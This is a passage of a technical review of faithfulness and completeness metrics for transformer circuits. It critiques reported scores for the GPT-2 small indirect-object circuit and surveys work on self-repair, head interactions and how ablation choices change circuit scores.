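DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed both scores for a benchmark of models that explain their decisions about text. An explanation there is a rationale, a snippet of the input that supports the decision, such as the phrases in a film review that make it positive. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted answer on the full text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

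$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model becomes much less confident without the snippet. A low sufficiency score means that the snippet alone almost restores the original confidence, so lower sufficiency is better.

Mahale replaced words with heads, probabilities with logit differences and subtraction with ratios, and reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better. More importantly, ERASER runs the model on the snippet alone, while Mahale's formula adds up the heads' individual contributions and divides the sum by the clean logit difference. No run therefore tests whether the six heads are enough by themselves.

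F1 also has a new meaning. DeYoung and colleagues used it for the agreement between a model's rationales and those that people had marked, which they kept apart from faithfulness because a snippet can look reasonable to people without having influenced the model. Mahale uses it for the harmonic mean of sufficiency $S$ and comprehensiveness $C$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SC}{S + C}$$

With $S$ at 100%, this reduces to $2C/(1+C)$. The F1 of 36.0% is therefore the comprehensiveness of 22% in another form.

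DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and preferred "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to favour any one metric. They also published the scores of random rationales, averaged over ten draws, so readers can see how much better than chance a method does. On film reviews, the explanation method LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, rationales taken from attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random words, and their sufficiency was identical to that of random words.

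### How 61.4% becomes 100%

Mahale reports that the six heads account for 61.4% of the logit difference and that the remaining 38.6% is spread over other heads. In the same paper, Mahale gives the six heads a sufficiency of 100% and concludes that they fully account for the prediction, without reconciling the two figures.

They have different denominators. The 61.4% is a share of the 6.89-logit gap between the clean value (3.36) and the corrupted one (−3.53), while sufficiency divides by the clean value alone. One possible reading, which is an inference and not something Mahale states, is that the contributions in the sufficiency formula are the same patching effects in logits:

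$$\frac{0.614 \times 6.89}{3.36} = 1.26$$

That is 126%, and a cap at 100% would produce the published figure. Mahale reports a sufficiency of 100.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, and 50 prompts would be very unlikely to all score exactly 100% without a cap. If the score is capped, any set of heads whose effects add up to 49% of the gap scores 100%, because 3.36 is 49% of 6.89. A set that restored the whole gap would score 205% before the cap.

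Glassbox's documentation instead attributes the 100% to a calculation that keeps the circuit intact and corrupts everything else, which is not the formula in the paper. If the six effects simply added up, this calculation would leave a logit difference of −3.53 + 4.23 = 0.70, or 21% of the clean value. Effects often do not add up, so the documentation's explanation could still be right, but the heads would have to do far better together than their separate effects suggest. A standard deviation of zero would be just as surprising under this calculation.

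### Six random heads

Mahale scored two baselines the same way. One chooses six heads by the entropy of their attention, which measures how widely the attention is spread, and the other chooses six at random.

| Six heads chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention entropy | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random choice | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

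The circuit beats the attention baseline by 75% on F1, the comparison emphasised in the text, but it beats random heads by 1% when the difference is calculated the same way. Both baselines score higher than the circuit on comprehensiveness, so removing six random heads reduced the model's performance more than removing the six selected by patching.

In the table, this F1 score does not separate a deliberately chosen circuit from a random one. That does not mean the random heads matter more. Mahale does not say how many random sets went into the average, and a single set of six has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 26 published heads, so it could score well by chance. Comprehensiveness also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for the circuit. Ablating a head can also hurt the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

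The circuit's narrow lead depends entirely on sufficiency, and so on the denominator and the apparent cap. If the reading above is right and the cap never affected the random heads, using the whole gap as the denominator would give the circuit a sufficiency of 61.4% and the random heads 22.8%. The F1 scores would then be 32.4% and 25.4%, a lead of seven points instead of 0.4. The random heads' sufficiency is also hard to explain. If the effects of all 144 heads added up to the full gap, six random ones would on average cover 4% of it, which is about 9% of the clean logit difference, far below the 46.7% in the table.

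### Failures on single prompts

Averages hide how much the effect of removing the six heads varies across prompts. On 17 of the 50 prompts (34%), removing them lowered the logit difference by less than 15%. Mahale counts these prompts as failures and found that head 10.10, which is not among the six, appears in 82% of them. In the published circuit, 10.10 is a backup head that behaves much like an ordinary name mover. Mahale does not say how often 10.10 appears on the other 33 prompts, and if it is just as common there, its presence does not help explain the failures.

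Adding head 10.10 to the circuit lowered F1 from 36.0% to 34.4%. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have fallen to about 21%, so removing seven heads hurt the model slightly less than removing six. Mahale takes this as a sign of redundancy rather than a missing part, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about backup heads. Another, simpler problem is that the six heads are the most important on average, but an explanation is about one prompt, where other heads may matter more. Mahale acknowledges this and suggests choosing the heads separately for each prompt.

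The paper also reports no correlation between the model's confidence and comprehensiveness ($r = 0.009$), and concludes that users cannot judge an explanation by the model's confidence. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.29, so a modest correlation remains possible.

### A quality score of 99%

The last stage of the pipeline turns the circuit into text. It either fills in a template or gives a language model the head names, attention percentages and confidence and asks for one or two sentences. On 30 prompts, the language model's explanations scored 99% for quality and the templates scored 60%, which Mahale reports as a 66% improvement.

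The score is the average of five checks: whether the text mentions specific heads, gives attention percentages, names the prediction, names the indirect object and names the subject. On the Mary and John prompt, the prediction and the indirect object are both "Mary", so that one word satisfies two of the five checks. The templates failed two checks because they omitted the percentages and the subject's name. The language model's instructions included the percentages, so it only had to copy them. The template that Mahale describes in the methods section has a slot for the percentage, but the example in the results contains only "high attention".

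None of the five checks tests whether the explanation is true. A sentence that credited the answer to an irrelevant head, with an invented percentage, would get full marks if it included both names. The methods section also lists different criteria from the appendix that explains the scoring. It requires an explanation to refer to the mechanism and stay under 50 words, where the appendix has the two names instead. The language model's explanations averaged 47 words, so some might well have lost points under a strict length limit.

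### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that a high score on the ERASER measures guarantees little. Text with words deleted looks different from ordinary text, so they trained a small classifier to distinguish full texts, rationales alone, and texts with the rationale removed. They then wrapped the original model in a program that uses this classifier. The program returns the model's normal answer for a full text, reports complete confidence in the predicted answer for a rationale alone, and reports no confidence in that answer for a text without its rationale.

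On ordinary inputs, the wrapped model gave the same predictions and explanations as before. But on film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Hsia and colleagues reversed the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and with that sign comprehensiveness and sufficiency can add up to at most 1. The wrapper raised this total from −0.05 to 0.77 even for random explanations, while LIME, the best ordinary method, scored 0.37 without it.

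A stricter test, EVAL-X, did not solve the problem. It uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. Hsia and colleagues took the predicted answer and picked the ten words in the text most typical of it, without consulting the model further. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these words, close enough to the original model's 92.5% that they passed as genuine explanations.

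The weakness that Hsia and colleagues exploited in text classifiers also applies to circuits. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how a model behaves when part of its input or network is missing, which never happens in normal use. Two models that behave identically in normal use can therefore get very different scores. There is no evidence, however, that anyone has manipulated GPT-2 to make a circuit look better.

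### What Glassbox and CircuitKIT print

Glassbox turns sufficiency, comprehensiveness and F1 into a grade from A to D, for companies that must document high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Its documentation is evidence only of what the tool reports, and its figures for IOI in GPT-2 small do not agree with each other or with the paper.

| Source of the figures | Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
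|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale's paper | 6 | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Glassbox, approximate sufficiency | 26 | 80.0% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| Glassbox, exact sufficiency | 26 | about 100% | 37.2% | not given |
| Glassbox, citing the paper | 26 | 100% | 22% | 64% |

The last row cannot be right, because the harmonic mean of 100% and 22% is 36%. An F1 of 64% would need a comprehensiveness of 47%. The documentation also offers the "canonical" circuit of Wang and colleagues as a ready-made hypothesis, but with 13 heads instead of 26.

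The 80% and the 100% come from the same tool and task. The approximate figure uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each head, adds up the estimates and divides by the clean logit difference. The exact figure comes from keeping the circuit and corrupting the rest. Which figure is used can change the grade. The documentation gives a C to an F1 of 48.8%, but a C requires at least 50%, so the grade should be a D. With the exact sufficiency, F1 would be about 54%, which is a C. A credit-scoring example gets a B with an F1 of 61%, although the table of grades requires 65%. Glassbox flags the approximate sufficiency in its output, and the documentation states that the thresholds are the developer's own and that no EU regulator has endorsed them.

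CircuitKIT, the library by Seth and colleagues, reports six diagnostics separately. Two run the circuit by itself, with everything outside it either set to its values on the corrupted prompt (patching) or replaced with zeros or averages (ablation). The other four test whether different samples of prompts lead to the same circuit, whether the score holds up when the prompts change, whether the circuit outperforms random circuits of the same size, and whether it also works on a related task.

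For an IOI circuit of 46 components in GPT-2 small, the summary lists scores of 0.9701 for patching and 0.3317 for ablation. Both scores are meant to measure how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, and both use the same formula. The methods differ only in the values they substitute for the rest of the model. A reader who saw only one score would think the circuit either nearly complete or mostly inadequate, depending on which score it was.

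Seth and colleagues also leave negative scores unchanged by default. In one test, they looked for the circuit behind a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests. The circuit scored 0.854 on patching but −2.61 on ablation because, in isolation, it favored compliance over refusal, a reversal that a floor of zero would have hidden.

Mahale's headline figures are not checked against random circuits. On IOI, a circuit in Gemma-2-2B had a perfect patching score of 1.000, but its logit difference was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit with the same patching score had 7.2 times the logit difference of a random one.

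None of CircuitKIT's six diagnostics removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running, so it has no equivalent of Mahale's comprehensiveness and does not test for backup heads. Good scores also do not show that a circuit contains the published heads. One method's circuit for IOI scored 0.894 on patching and 1.000 on ablation, but none of the published heads were among its 15 highest-ranked components, 12 of which were MLPs.

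### Which readings are justified

The comprehensiveness figure has the most direct meaning. Ablating these six heads together reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by an average of 22% on 50 prompts from two templates, though this result depends on the type of ablation, which Mahale does not name. Mahale attributes the remaining 78% to backup mechanisms, but the evidence for those comes from the ablation experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the pipeline includes no similar experiment.

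The 61.4% justifies ranking these six heads above the others, because they restored the most when Mahale patched the heads one at a time. It does not show that together they produce 61.4% of the answer, let alone that they are enough to produce all of it.

None of the scores evaluates the sentence a user would read. In the paper's example, the language model generates the explanation that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head 9.9 gives "Mary" 66.5% of its attention and "John" 7.0%. The sentence mentions one head, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured for all six together. Head 9.9 alone restored 17.4% of the gap. A fair score for this sentence would require ablating that head alone and testing whether the attention described caused the prediction. Mahale says that no people evaluated the explanations and that the work covers one small model and one task. Mahale also warns that a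 comprehensiveness of 22% means the explanations capture only part of the mechanism, and that leaving this out could make users overconfident.

A good score also doesn't reliably predict what happens when someone uses a circuit to modify a model. Seth and colleagues used ten methods of ranking components to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B's attention heads and MLP components to remove, then tested the model on yes/no questions. Methods with better patching scores tended to leave a less accurate model (rank correlation −0.78). When they used the rankings to choose which parts of a model to store at higher precision, the ablation score predicted how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.73), but the patching score did not. They caution that the pruning result comes from a single model and task, and that the correlation changes sign on other tasks.

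## Why do the effects of single heads not add up to the effect of the circuit?

Adding up the effects of single heads assumes that each head makes the same difference whatever the other heads do. This assumption fails in the IOI circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched corrupted outputs into the 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Patching one head at a time lowered the logit difference by amounts that add up to 5.66, while patching all 26 at once lowered it by 4.75. The three name movers account for only 0.20 of the 5.66. When clean outputs are instead copied into the corrupted run, the effects of the same three heads add up to 4.48.

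Backup heads and negative heads, the two complications in the toy model, explain part of the difference. The rest comes from heads that have almost no effect unless other heads are working too.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused backup heads to take over from the ablated name movers, and left open whether the same thing happens elsewhere. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They took 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and compared every layer's direct contribution to the answer before and after. In their examples, when one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower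 the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A small formula from the same work explains why an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Let a component write $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and let a later component add $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

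If the later component's output $f$ is always $-x$, it cancels the first component's output $x$, and $y$ is 0 with or without the first component. If $f$ is 0 when $x$ is present and $u$ when $x$ is missing, the later component is a backup, and $y$ is always $u$. Ablating the first component leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, although it contributes nothing to $y$ in the first case and normally produces all of $y$ in the second.

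*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that no simple rule described it. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

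Part of the repair involves no backup at all. It comes from the final layer normalisation, which, as Oskin pointed out, divides by a smaller number once components are gone. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it lowers the divisor enough to make $S/S'$ equal 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

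### Copy suppression

The negative heads that Wang and colleagues found lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. In a sentence beginning "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers ablated everything in the head's output except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

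On IOI prompts, the name movers copy "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary". Ablating the name movers therefore removes the suppression too, as with the negative head in the toy model. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads after such an ablation.

Backup heads repair the output differently. While the name movers are copying a name, the backup heads attend to it less, and once the copying stops they attend to it more and raise its logit. What triggers this change is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues removed from the signal the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, which they had expected to be the trigger, but this made little difference to most of the backup heads. Negative heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 stops suppressing a word, the other negative head,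 11.10, often suppresses it instead.

### Splitting a patching effect in two

Vaidyanathan and colleagues put these cases into one framework. Every head has a bypass, made up of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer, which carries information past the head to later layers. Patching a head changes its output, but the bypass still carries information from the original prompt, and later layers combine the two.

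Let $Y(r, h)$ be the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head's output comes from prompt $h$, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. Four runs cover every combination. Denoising compares two of them, and the result is the head's pure effect:

$$\text{pure} = Y(x, c) - Y(x, x)$$

Noising compares the other two:

$$\text{noising} = Y(c, c) - Y(c, x)$$

Both measure what happens when the head's output changes from corrupted to clean, but the rest of the model is on a different prompt in each. Their difference is the interaction:

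$$\text{interaction} = Y(c, c) - Y(c, x) - Y(x, c) + Y(x, x)$$

The noising effect is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction. The interaction is positive if the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt, and negative if the effect is smaller.

For head 9.9, the strongest name mover, the pure effect is +2.575, the interaction is −2.281 and the noising effect is only +0.294. Copy suppression probably explains much of the gap between the pure and noising effects. The corrupted prompts come from the ABC distribution, with three unrelated names, so they contain no "Mary" for a negative head to attend to, and restoring head 9.9 there adds its full effect. On the clean prompt, the negative heads already cancel part of that effect, and ablating head 9.9 reduces this cancellation. The backup heads seem to matter less, since ablating head 9.9 alone raised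 the noising effects of the eight backup heads by only about 0.3 in total.

A head's pure effect is measured in a model that is reading an unrelated prompt, while its noising effect is measured in a model that can compensate for losing the head, so the pure effect is not necessarily more accurate.

The interaction vanishes if the rest of the computation is affine, meaning that it only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds a constant. Let $\delta_h$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts and $\delta_r$ the change in its bypass. If the logit difference is $b + w \cdot z$, where $z$ is the residual stream that the head writes to, then the head's change adds $w \cdot \delta_h$ whichever prompt the bypass is on. The pure and noising effects are equal. Real transformers are not affine, because attention multiplies queries by keys, MLPs apply a curved function and layer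 normalisation divides by the size of the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that in general

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_h^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_r$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to $z$, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction can therefore be large only if the change of prompt moves both the head and its bypass, and if the later computation curves between those points. (Transformers compiled from short programs mostly lack such curvature, and their interactions are close to zero.)

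### Which heads each ranking misses

Researchers often choose the heads with the highest patching scores as the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues published both effects for all 26 heads, and the table shows their sums by class, in logits. The last two columns show how many heads in each class rank among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Class (heads) | Pure | Interaction | Noising | In top 26 by pure effect | In top 26 by noising |
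|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (3) | 4.48 | −4.28 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| Backup name mover (8) | 1.07 | −0.62 | 0.45 | 7 | 4 |
| Negative name mover (2) | −2.46 | 0.39 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 0.56 | 3.11 | 3.67 | 3 | 4 |
| Duplicate token (3) | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 3 |
| Induction (4) | 0.03 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 1 | 4 |
| Previous token (2) | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0 | 2 |
| All 26 | 3.51 | 2.15 | 5.66 | 14 | 19 |

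Noising ranks the heads at the end of the circuit too low. Head 9.6, a name mover, ranks second of 144 heads by pure effect but 142nd by noising, because ablating it alone raises the logit difference by 0.47. Backup head 9.0 ranks 12th by pure effect and 128th by noising.

The pure effect almost entirely misses the heads that detect the repeated name, because these heads affect the output only through other heads. S-inhibition head 8.6 has the largest noising effect of any head, +1.214, but a pure effect of −0.021. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run can still steer the name movers away from a position, but the corrupted prompt contains other names, such as Alice and Bob, and copying either one doesn't favor "Mary" over "John".

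The negative heads come last in both rankings, but a ranking by absolute size would recover them. The pure effects also vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

### Groups of heads

Measuring both effects for every head is still not enough to predict what a circuit does as a whole, because the heads also interact with one another. Let $E(C)$ be the drop in logit difference when a researcher patches corrupted outputs into all the heads in $C$ at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem for sets of heads is

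$$E(C) = \sum_{h \in C} \text{pure}_h + \sum_{h \in C} \text{interaction}_h + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} \text{cross}(T)$$

The last sum has one term for every group of two or more heads. For a pair, the term is what the joint effect adds to the separate ones:

$$\text{cross}(A, B) = E(\{A, B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$$

One joint run is enough to find the total of all these terms, which is 4.75 − 5.66 = −0.91 for the IOI circuit. The total is modest because larger terms of opposite sign partly cancel.

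Negative terms arise when one head feeds another. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 has an effect of 1.21 and ablating induction head 5.5 has an effect of 1.08, but ablating both has an effect of 1.79 rather than the sum, 2.30, because part of what head 5.5 does passes through head 8.6. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition have a negative term.

Positive terms arise when components can replace each other. In the greater-than circuit, ablating MLP 1 lowers the model's score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107. Hanna and colleagues, who found the circuit, had not ablated combinations of MLPs, so this overlap is a new finding.

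The same test gives mixed results for the IOI backup heads. For three of the four that resemble name movers, the noising effect barely changed when the researchers ablated the name movers. Head 11.2 changed the most, from hurting the answer in the intact model (−0.36) to helping it once the name movers were ablated (+0.24).

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied why backup heads are hard to find. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, but ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. They also proved that a fully dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, in which case no score computed from those quantities in the intact model can distinguish the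 two.

Their remedy is to ablate a known set of heads first, then rank the other heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. With the name movers as the known set, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating other trios of heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not on how much damage the ablation does. Holding the layer normalisation fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so the result isn't an artefact of rescaling either.

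These percentages are measured against Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads, which Gong and colleagues' own results suggest is incomplete. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding chosen heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond. Holding the eight listed heads caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, while holding the eight heads that their method ranked highest caused a further loss of 0.90. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also has to start from a set of already identified heads.

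### Ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

The largest interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured is between the circuit and the rest of the model. Patching corrupted outputs into all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 circuit heads. Patching all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

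The 3.68 is close to the model's entire logit difference on the clean prompts. Each corrupted prompt uses the same template as its clean partner, so both end in the same token. Once every head's output comes from the corrupted run, nothing from the clean prompt reaches the last position, and the model makes the same prediction as it does for the corrupted prompt. That prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference should average about zero. Patching only the circuit makes the model prefer the wrong name by about 1.1 logits, a removal share of 129%.

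The other 118 heads have opposite effects depending on whether the circuit is intact. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so in that case they were pushing the model towards "John". The difference between the two effects is a cross term of −2.52. The share of the answer that belongs to the heads outside the circuit therefore depends on whether the circuit is running, and is about 39% if it is and about −29% if it is not.

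### When a summed share is safe to use

The pure effects of the 26 heads add up to 95% of the same 3.68, and their noising effects add up to 154%. The 95% comes mostly from adding the name movers' 122% and the negative heads' −67%, so it does not mean that the pure effects explain nearly all of the behaviour. The 13 heads that detect the repetition and steer the name movers together contribute about 12%, although the circuit cannot work without them.

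When interactions are this large, the effect of each single head is still a correct measurement of one intervention, and it can help a researcher pick heads to study further. But the sum of these effects does not measure how much of the behaviour the heads produce together.

Interactions shrink when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same, as the formula with $\delta_h$ and $\delta_r$ implies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the correlation between the ranking of heads by pure effect and the ranking by noising, where 1 means identical order. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for a task in which the prompts differ by one singular or plural word. For IOI it was 0.919 with the two names swapped and 0.509 with ABC prompts. But when the names are swapped, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 by noising, even though one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with ABC prompts. The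 interactions are small partly because both prompts contain the repetition that those heads detect, which is probably also true of Mahale's prompts.

Even if the two rankings agree closely, the effects may not add up, because the rankings do not measure the cross terms. The direct check is to patch the whole set at once and compare the result with the sum of the single-head effects. A match would justify a summed share for that set of heads, on those prompts and with that kind of patching, though it could also come from large cross terms that cancel. Repeating the check on a few smaller groups within the set would make that explanation less likely.

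Results from GPT-2 small may not predict well how often the check will succeed in other models. On IOI with ABC prompts, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token and without any ablation. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so in the other five, ablating a layer can cause a response that experiments on the IOI circuit would never have revealed.

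## How far does the share depend on the way it is measured?

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit comes from one particular test. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and model the same but changed details of the test that might look minor. Some changes lowered the score, and others raised it far above 100%.

A researcher who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices and then pick a metric for the result.

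| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLPs, the query, key and value parts of heads, or single neurons |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit does not specify |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
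| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

### Three circuits under different tests

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves intact some connections that are not in the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100% and the average was close to 150%. They found this worrying because their test matches the published hypothesis more closely than the original did.

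| Change to the IOI test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

The size of the averaging set matters because an average over a few prompts still contains some information about the names in them. Miller and colleagues suspect that this information pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a large average removes the original information without adding any. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.

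The docstring circuit's score was just as sensitive to the test method. In the original test, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of whole heads with their values on other prompts, and the circuit gave the right argument name 58% of the time, against 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much higher with averages as the replacement values than with values from other prompts. Its score also dropped sharply when they restricted it to the token positions in its description, which suggests that part of the model's computation happens at other positions.

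Nanda and colleagues described the sports-players circuit in 2023 while studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If a researcher mean-ablates the whole model, it picks the right sport about 33% of the time, the rate for guessing. If the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the rate is 0%, because those values carry the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with values from other prompts, and did far better with averages. Nanda and colleagues were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so this result does not refute their work.

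### Why the ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that these differences are more than measurement error. Their clearest example comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the function of every part is known in advance. One compiled model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the correct circuit for that ablation leaves the edge out. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the correct circuit for zero ablation includes the edge.

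This mismatch in ablation methods had already affected a published result. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC and two other discovery algorithms against the circuit needed under zero ablation, although all three algorithms search by replacing activations with values from other prompts. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues changed the target to the circuit that matches the algorithms' own ablation method, and adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges, as ACDC does. All three then recovered the target perfectly.

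They conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit without a specified ablation and metric. On IOI, zero ablation also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the components that supply it to score well. Replacing activations with their averages over ABC prompts preserves this information, because a name comes next in those prompts too. The circuit then only has to choose between the names.

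This argument does not make every ablation equally good. Some choices follow from what the researcher says the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues hold that a circuit described as edges should be tested on edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes the same position and reports that testing whole components raised apparent accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85. Other choices affect only the quality of the measurement. For example, an average over too few prompts is a noisier version of a larger average rather than a measure of a different task. Miller and colleagues see no clearly correct choice between averages and values from other prompts.

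### S2 hacking

Mean ablation can also give a circuit part of the answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that its supposed rule cannot solve. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause of the usual prompt. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no name to answer with. In a longer version, "Mary" occurs three times. Wang and colleagues had run similar prompts only on the full model, but Nainani and colleagues also ran them on the circuit, with 200 prompts of each kind.

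| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model does worse on the harder prompts, but the circuit does almost as well on them as on the originals. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and called it S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject, "John". In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original prompts have no second "Mary". Mean ablation therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" repeats. The circuit detects only the repetition of "John", so the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" every time. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second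 mention of each name in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

Nainani and colleagues then added ten edges to the circuit so that the second "Mary" could also reach the detecting heads, and the share fell from 129% to 77%. On the longest prompts, 20 extra edges lowered it from 259% to 79%. The circuit had the same 26 heads throughout, so the share depended on which connections between those heads the test left intact.

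S2 hacking does not occur on the original prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name, so it does not explain the original 87%. Because of it, however, a researcher who tested the circuit on new prompts and checked only whether it gave the right name would have concluded that it generalises almost perfectly.

### What averages hide

An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts in the IOI, docstring and greater-than tasks. They replaced the values of the edges outside each circuit with values from corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

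They did this for a million pairs of prompts per task, in two versions. In the matched version, the corrupted prompt resembled the clean one as in the original experiments, so both prompts in an IOI pair had the same place and object. In the mixed version, any clean prompt could go with any corrupted one.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
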